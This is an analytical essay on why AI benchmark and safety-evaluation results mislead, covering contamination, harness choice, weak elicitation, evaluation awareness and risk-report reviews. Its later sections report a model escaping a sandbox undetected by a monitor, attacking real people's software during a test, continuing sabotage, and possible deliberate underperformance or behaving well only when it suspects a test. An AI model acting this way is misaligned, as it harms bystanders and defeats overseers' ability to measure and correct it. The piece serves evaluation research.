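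Such tests are expensive. Epoch allowed $300 per problem, or about $20,000 for the run. GPT-6 Astra eventually solved five of the problems, but all its attempts together cost more than $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions to a related collection of open problems. The fees help pay for new problems to replace those that have been solved.

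Once people publish the solutions, later models may learn them in training. Epoch suggests removing any problem that somebody solved before a model's training data ended, then comparing all models on the rest. This is fair to the new model but not to the old ones, because it removes the problems they solved. For example, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score would fall from 3% to zero without the two problems it solved.

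Scores are hard to compare over time when a benchmark changes. ARC Prize releases a new version about once a year, and a score of 60% on one version cannot be compared directly with 60% on the next. Connecting the two scales requires running the same models on both versions, as Cognition did for FrontierCode. This is impossible if developers have already withdrawn the older models.

### Collecting the questions that models get wrong

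Some organisers look for new questions that current models fail. *Dynabench* (2021) gives the example of Adversarial NLI, a language test that people built over several rounds so that it would stay difficult as models improved.

Progress on this kind of benchmark can stall, as Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved. In their basic design, each round has three steps:

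1. Developers train a model on the current data. It still gets a small share of that data wrong, which we can call $\varepsilon$.
2. People collect examples that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these with the earlier data, and developers train the next model on the mixture.

After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error at most on the order of $\varepsilon^2$, provided the starting data closely resemble the examples that matter. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, this is on the order of 1%. The vote does better because it gets an example wrong only if at least two of the models do.

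Further rounds do not guarantee improvement, because later models can fail on examples that earlier ones got right. With ten equal batches of data, for example, a model that is 90% accurate overall can get one entire batch wrong. Mislabeled examples make this worse because a good model appears to fail on them, so people keep collecting them and their share of the data grows.

Shirali and colleagues also studied a layered design that runs several of these processes and combines the results. It can reduce the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, but it is much harder to organise.

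These results apply to benchmarks that also supply the training data, so they do not show that fresh test questions each year would stop being useful. But choosing questions that a model gets wrong can make a test unfair even if nobody trains on them. If organisers keep only the questions that model A failed, A will score close to zero, while an equally good model B may get many of them right.

### Two scores for the same model

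An outside evaluator can run every model in the same way, but someone has to decide what counts as the same way. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize first tested them all with a "standard harness", which carries over a model's earlier reasoning only through any notes the model writes. ARC Prize now also reports results from a "provider adapter harness", which uses the developer's own tools for preserving the model's reasoning and summarising long sessions.

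| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other two adapted scores come from its *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the remaining standard scores in two November 2026 posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

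The choice of set-up changes which company's model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine points in the standard set-up and loses by about two in the adapted one. This can happen even if nobody has leaked a question or tuned a model to the test.

Comparing scores from different set-ups can also exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's list of results shows 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first score comes from the standard set-up and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, so about 40% of the apparent jump came from the change of set-up.

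OpenAI objected to ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up before GPT-6 came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarising its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its products use these settings. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

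The standard set-up is better for comparing models under identical conditions, and the adapted one is closer to what customers use. Publishing both scores is the best solution, but an evaluator cannot control which one a company advertises. ARC Prize released both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, yet OpenAI based its announcement on the 99.9%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

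### What outside evaluators depend on

Evaluators need money and access to the models, and AI companies can supply both. GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses the donations and promises donors no influence over its tests. Its staff must stay out of decisions about a company's models if they have a personal interest in that company, and a panel of outside academics reviews its methods.

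ARC Prize also makes it harder for companies to hide a bad result. If it tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the model becoming public. But the rule does not cover variants that a company never releases, so a company could still test several and release the best.

#### The December deadline for auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. At a meeting on 3 December, they and the White House agreed on the first deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same.

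The companies must also publish plans for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and set minimum internal safety controls by the end of January, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Stan (2026) also reports January dates for board reviews in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

If companies let auditors see internal records, the auditors could count how many variants a company tested, check when it chose its set-up and look for test questions in the training data. But their announced job is to monitor safety, not to check advertised benchmark scores. Each company also hires its own auditor, and Faisal notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

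### Competitions with new data

Sculley and colleagues think competitions can solve most of these problems. Many teams take the same new test at the same time, so none of them has seen it before. In the most secure kind, teams submit their models and the organiser runs them without an internet connection, so the questions never reach a developer's server.

Organisers have several ways to make sure that no model has seen the answers:

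- In CAFA 5, a competition to predict what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions for proteins whose functions nobody had yet established. The organisers scored them months later, using newly published laboratory findings.
- The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime.
- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems specially for the competition.

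Competitions can still leak information by accident. In a Kaggle competition on detecting signals from space, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels, so entrants could work out the answers from the files' timestamps. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a published paper described the test data and some teams used it. Sculley and colleagues argue that large competitions at least expose such mistakes quickly, because thousands of people examine the same task.

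The main problem is that the most secure competitions leave out most frontier models. A company would have to hand its model to the organiser, and companies that sell access to closed models have strong reasons not to. Google's rivals might also hesitate to give their best models to Kaggle, which Google owns. In the 2025 ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. ARC Prize reports that the winner scored 24% on the private tasks, at $0.20 per task. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, but that model was not subject to the competition's rules.

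### The closest match to Kaggle

A combination of all three remedies could come close to the arrangement that made the Kaggle evidence so convincing:

1. Developers give an independent evaluator final versions of their models.
2. The evaluator then collects fresh questions and splits them at random into two parts.
3. It runs every model offline, using set-ups that it has published in advance.
4. Developers see their scores on the first part and can use them to improve later models.
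5. The evaluator tests those later models once on the second part and publishes every result.

The difference between a later model's scores on the two parts would directly estimate how much tuning had inflated its score on the first, as it does on Kaggle. This would hold however many variants a company had tested privately on other benchmarks, because the company could not have chosen a variant for its luck on the untouched questions.

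This arrangement would still differ from most Kaggle competitions in an important way, because the companies would not all train on the same data. One company could prepare its model for the type of task much more thoroughly than another, which would give it an advantage even on fresh questions of that type. The evaluator could give every model the same extra training before the test, but that would take even more access and computing power.

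Test size would be another problem. Roelofs and colleagues suggested at least 10,000 examples. At the $300 per problem that Epoch allowed for the Erdős problems, testing one model on that many would cost $3 million. A much cheaper test of short questions could be large enough, but we would learn less from it about the long tasks that people increasingly want frontier models to do.

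## Safety and dangerous-capability tests, where pressure can run the other way

Hidden questions, fresh tests and outside evaluators mostly guard against scores that are too high. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score that is too low can do more harm. These evaluations test whether a model could give someone serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers often decide in advance how they will respond if a model has such a capability, such as by adding safeguards or delaying the release. A low score can therefore save a company money and let it go ahead with the release.

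*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei lists safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially", including delaying Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and putting strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models. He says Anthropic has these safeguards partly because of "concerning results" in trials of how much the models help people with biology.

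Other safety evaluations test whether a model behaves well, for example whether it deceives users or sabotages its work. The developer wants a good score on these, as on an ordinary benchmark.

| | Ordinary benchmark | Dangerous-capability test | Test of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result that helps a release | High score | Low score | Good behaviour |
| Main way to get it undeservedly | Tuning, leaked answers, favourable set-ups | Testing the model with too little effort | Training on cases like the test |
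| Likely effect of leaked test material | Model looks too capable | Model looks too dangerous | Model may recognise the test and behave well only there |

Contamination is less worrying in a dangerous-capability test than elsewhere. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology exam will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. This errs on the side of caution, but contamination also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a high score that reflects real ability.

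### When a company wants to look dangerous

Developers have less reason to want low scores when customers want the ability being tested. A model that can break into software can also help a company find weaknesses in its own, so hacking skill is a selling point. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was both a public warning and an advertisement. The company withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability, but gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

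No legitimate customer wants help with a biological weapon, so a developer has less reason to exaggerate a model's score on that kind of test. But much of the underlying knowledge is useful in medical research, and a company may also want a reputation for taking danger seriously. Amodei acknowledges that people could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list. We therefore have to ask which result would have suited the developer on each test, and even then we can't infer the size of any error from the motive.

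### How weak elicitation lowers a score

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Ordinary benchmarks reward developers for doing this well, but on a dangerous-capability test, a developer can get a lower score by stopping early.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

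$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in a hundred. A tester who allows one attempt will conclude that the model almost always fails. Whether the higher figures matter depends on how easily an attacker could recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but somebody following a faulty laboratory procedure might need weeks to find out.

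Tools also affect scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one ARC-AGI-3 set-up and 99.9% in the other. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a hacking test with a limit of 80%, the choice of set-up would have determined whether the model exceeded the limit. OpenAI had a strong incentive to point out that the standard set-up held its models back, but it would have had much less incentive if the higher score had delayed a release.

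Refusals cause a similar problem. A model may decline to help with a cyberattack that it could carry out, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, without alerting a monitor that reviewed their actions. In the weakest sandbox, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. A company could truthfully report either figure, though the higher one is the better guide to what the model can do.

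#### Testing until the model passes

Luck can also help a developer that wants a low score. Suppose a company will release a model only if it succeeds on at most 20% of 100 dangerous tasks, and the model's true success rate is 24%. The model will pass about one time in five. If the company makes ten small changes that leave the true rate the same, and tests the model after each, at least one version will pass about nine times in ten. That figure assumes the versions' results are independent. Real versions would resemble each other, which would lower it, but each extra test would still raise the chance that at least one version passes.

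This is adaptive overfitting in reverse, and larger tests and fewer attempts would limit it, as they do on ordinary benchmarks. Neither would fix weak elicitation, because even a test with 50,000 tasks would only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs when testers make little effort to draw out its abilities.

A capable model might also deliberately underperform, in which case the score could be too low even if the testers did everything right.

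### A threshold needs the score itself

ImageNet's record is reassuring mainly about rankings, which held up even though models scored 11 to 14 points lower on new pictures. A ranking is of little use to a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it could complete at least half of all attacks of a certain type. Its old model scores 35% on a test of such attacks and its new one scores 42%, so it releases the new one. If both models succeed 12 percentage points more often on real attacks than on the test, their true success rates are 47% and 54%. The test ranked the models correctly, but the company still released one that is dangerous by its own standard.

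Many thresholds are also harder to measure than this one, because developers describe them in words, such as "significant help to a novice", and someone has to judge which test score matches the description. ImageNet researchers never had to make such a judgment, because no important decision depended on whether a model reached a particular accuracy.

#### A speed-up of 1.97

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its own research shows how close a result can be to a threshold. One danger the company monitors is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about this in August 2026. Publicly, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Privately, its central estimate was a speed-up of just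 below two times. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

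METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The margin of error, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This evidence shows that progress had probably sped up, but not whether its pace had doubled.

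Companies can also change their thresholds. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders can hardly tell a sensible revision from a convenient one if they can't see the evidence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rivals.

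#### When the tests run out

A dangerous-capability test can reassure only while models still fail it. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test no longer shows whether it is slightly or far above the threshold. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge what it could do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

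Staff surveys also have a poor record as measurements. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still wait days for a training run. But people who judge a model mainly by how it feels to work with could easily place it above or below a threshold by mistake.

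### Training that improves only the test score

On tests of safe behaviour, developers have the usual incentive to raise the score, and the problem of training on the test task returns. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried several kinds of training and measured the results with a test of fictional dilemmas that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and with separate audits.

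Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its behaviour on the test but not in the audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though the advice concerned other people's choices. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

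Someone who saw only the test results could have mistaken the narrow improvement for a general one. The audits revealed the difference because their cases were not close copies of the training cases. The experiment shows that a narrow improvement can look general even when no test questions have leaked, but it covers only one company's older models, so it doesn't show how often this happens in current ones.

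For ordinary benchmarks, Hardt and his colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. A multiple-choice exam can still show which model knows more after every model has practised the format. But this practice would be harmful for a test of safe behaviour, because the test is supposed to show how a model will act in situations nobody prepared it for, and practising on it would remove that information.

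Developers know about the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, includes a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. But readers of a published score usually can't see which cases a company used in training. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training "simply taught the models to game these benchmarks".

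### Models that suspect a test

Frontier models often recognize that they are being tested, which a photograph classifier cannot do. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

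The figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or even that it was convinced. To know how much it matters, we would need to know how the model acts when it suspects a test, how it acts when it doesn't, and how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If $s$ is the share of cases in which it suspects a test, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are its rates of misbehaviour with and without that suspicion, then

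$$\text{overall rate of misbehaviour} = s\,b_1 + (1-s)\,b_0$$

Suppose the model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, evaluators would see misbehaviour in 0.3% of them. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, it would misbehave in 4.8% of them, 16 times the rate in the evaluation. If it is suspicious in 90% of real conversations, the rate would be only 0.6%. These invented numbers show why the 96% figure is hard to interpret without a similar figure for ordinary use.

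High awareness also leaves evaluators with few useful runs. Out of 1,000, only about 40 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as 7%. If the model had suspected nothing and behaved well in all 1,000 runs, that upper limit would have been about 0.3%.

Even those 40 cases may be misleading, because a model can suspect something without writing it down. According to ifeng, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties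 that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

#### Which way suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. For each transcript of an automated audit, a judge scores how clearly the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect "a substantive choice". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than AISI's because the suspicion has to affect what the model does. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell whether the models would have acted worse, better or differently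 without the suspicion.

A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better because someone is watching, but it could also behave worse if it decides that nothing it does is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

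Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly believes this can do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

AISI's studies of sabotage have this second problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could tell tests from real use when asked to. In later tests, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage such research. It warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios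 and could not rule out an effect of evaluation awareness. AISI also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did, so how safe a model appears depends partly on whether the test is for starting sabotage or continuing it.

Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test and see what happens when they suppress that suspicion. The second approach requires access that outsiders often lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need this access, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely only on a model's outputs.

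### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

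Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

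So the reassuring conclusion depended largely on what the models could not do, although most of the discussion was about how they behaved. It holds only to the extent that the tests brought out the models' full abilities. A company that relies on its model's weakness also has to make a new argument each time the model improves, whereas one that has shown its model has good aims can hope to keep them in the next model.

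Some of these doubts also appear in Anthropic's report, which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it has found.

### A trial in a real laboratory

One way to avoid many of these problems is to measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups then attempted the same biology tasks in a real laboratory.

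Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which was not a significant difference. This is surprising given how well models of the time did on written biology tests. Evidently, a high benchmark score did not mean that a novice could use the model's advice to do the laboratory work successfully.

The trial does not rule out a large effect. Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, so the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way. AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate, to about 12.7%, without the trial detecting it. The researchers also combined results from the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

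A randomised trial measures practical help directly, so it handles contamination and confusion about what a score means well. Elicitation remains a problem, because novices may not know how to get the best out of a model. Trials are also slow and expensive. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial came from mid-2025, and much stronger ones had replaced them by late 2026. Amodei's mention of "concerning results" in Anthropic's own trials need not contradict Hong and colleagues' findings, because Anthropic may have used newer models or different tasks.

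### What a reassuring result can support

A low score or a clean audit can still justify a limited conclusion. To justify a broader one, a company needs evidence that a dangerous model would have produced a different result.

| Reassuring result | What it supports by itself | Extra evidence for a broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a dangerous-capability test | It fails with these tools and this much effort | Skilled outsiders, with more time and permission to train the model further, also fail |
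| The score is below the threshold | The model is below it on these tasks | The gap is wider than the likely error from chance, set-up and differences between test and real tasks |
| The model does no better than an older one | It is probably no more capable at this kind of task | Neither model is near the top of the scale, both had equally thorough testing, and the older one has caused no serious harm in use |
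| The model behaves well in simulated scenarios | It behaves well in scenarios like these when it may suspect a test | It also behaves well in audits unlike its training cases, when testers suppress its suspicion, and in records of real use |
| A trial finds no significant benefit to novices | A very large benefit from those models is unlikely | A larger trial, with current models and people trained to use them, also finds none |

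The ImageNet record helps directly only in comparing a model with an older one. If rankings hold up on new questions, a model that scores no higher than its predecessor is probably no more dangerous, even if both scores are wrong by ten points. This comparison works only if testers put the same effort into both models. It also can't help with a model that is clearly more capable than all earlier ones, which is the case people worry about most.

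Wide margins help too. A model that succeeds on 5% of tasks when the limit is 50% would stay below the limit even if its score shifted as much as scores did on ImageNet. Better elicitation could still close the gap, so the margin is convincing only if testers have tried hard and extra effort has stopped raising the score. Six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could check this if they can see records of what the testers tried.

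Experience with a released model can supply some of the evidence that tests cannot. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers write that they would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Millions of real conversations can reveal fairly rare misbehaviour if somebody would notice it. They reveal much less about harm that takes months to appear, and they come too late to inform the decision to release the model. Staff may also have been using the model for the company's own research for some time before its release.
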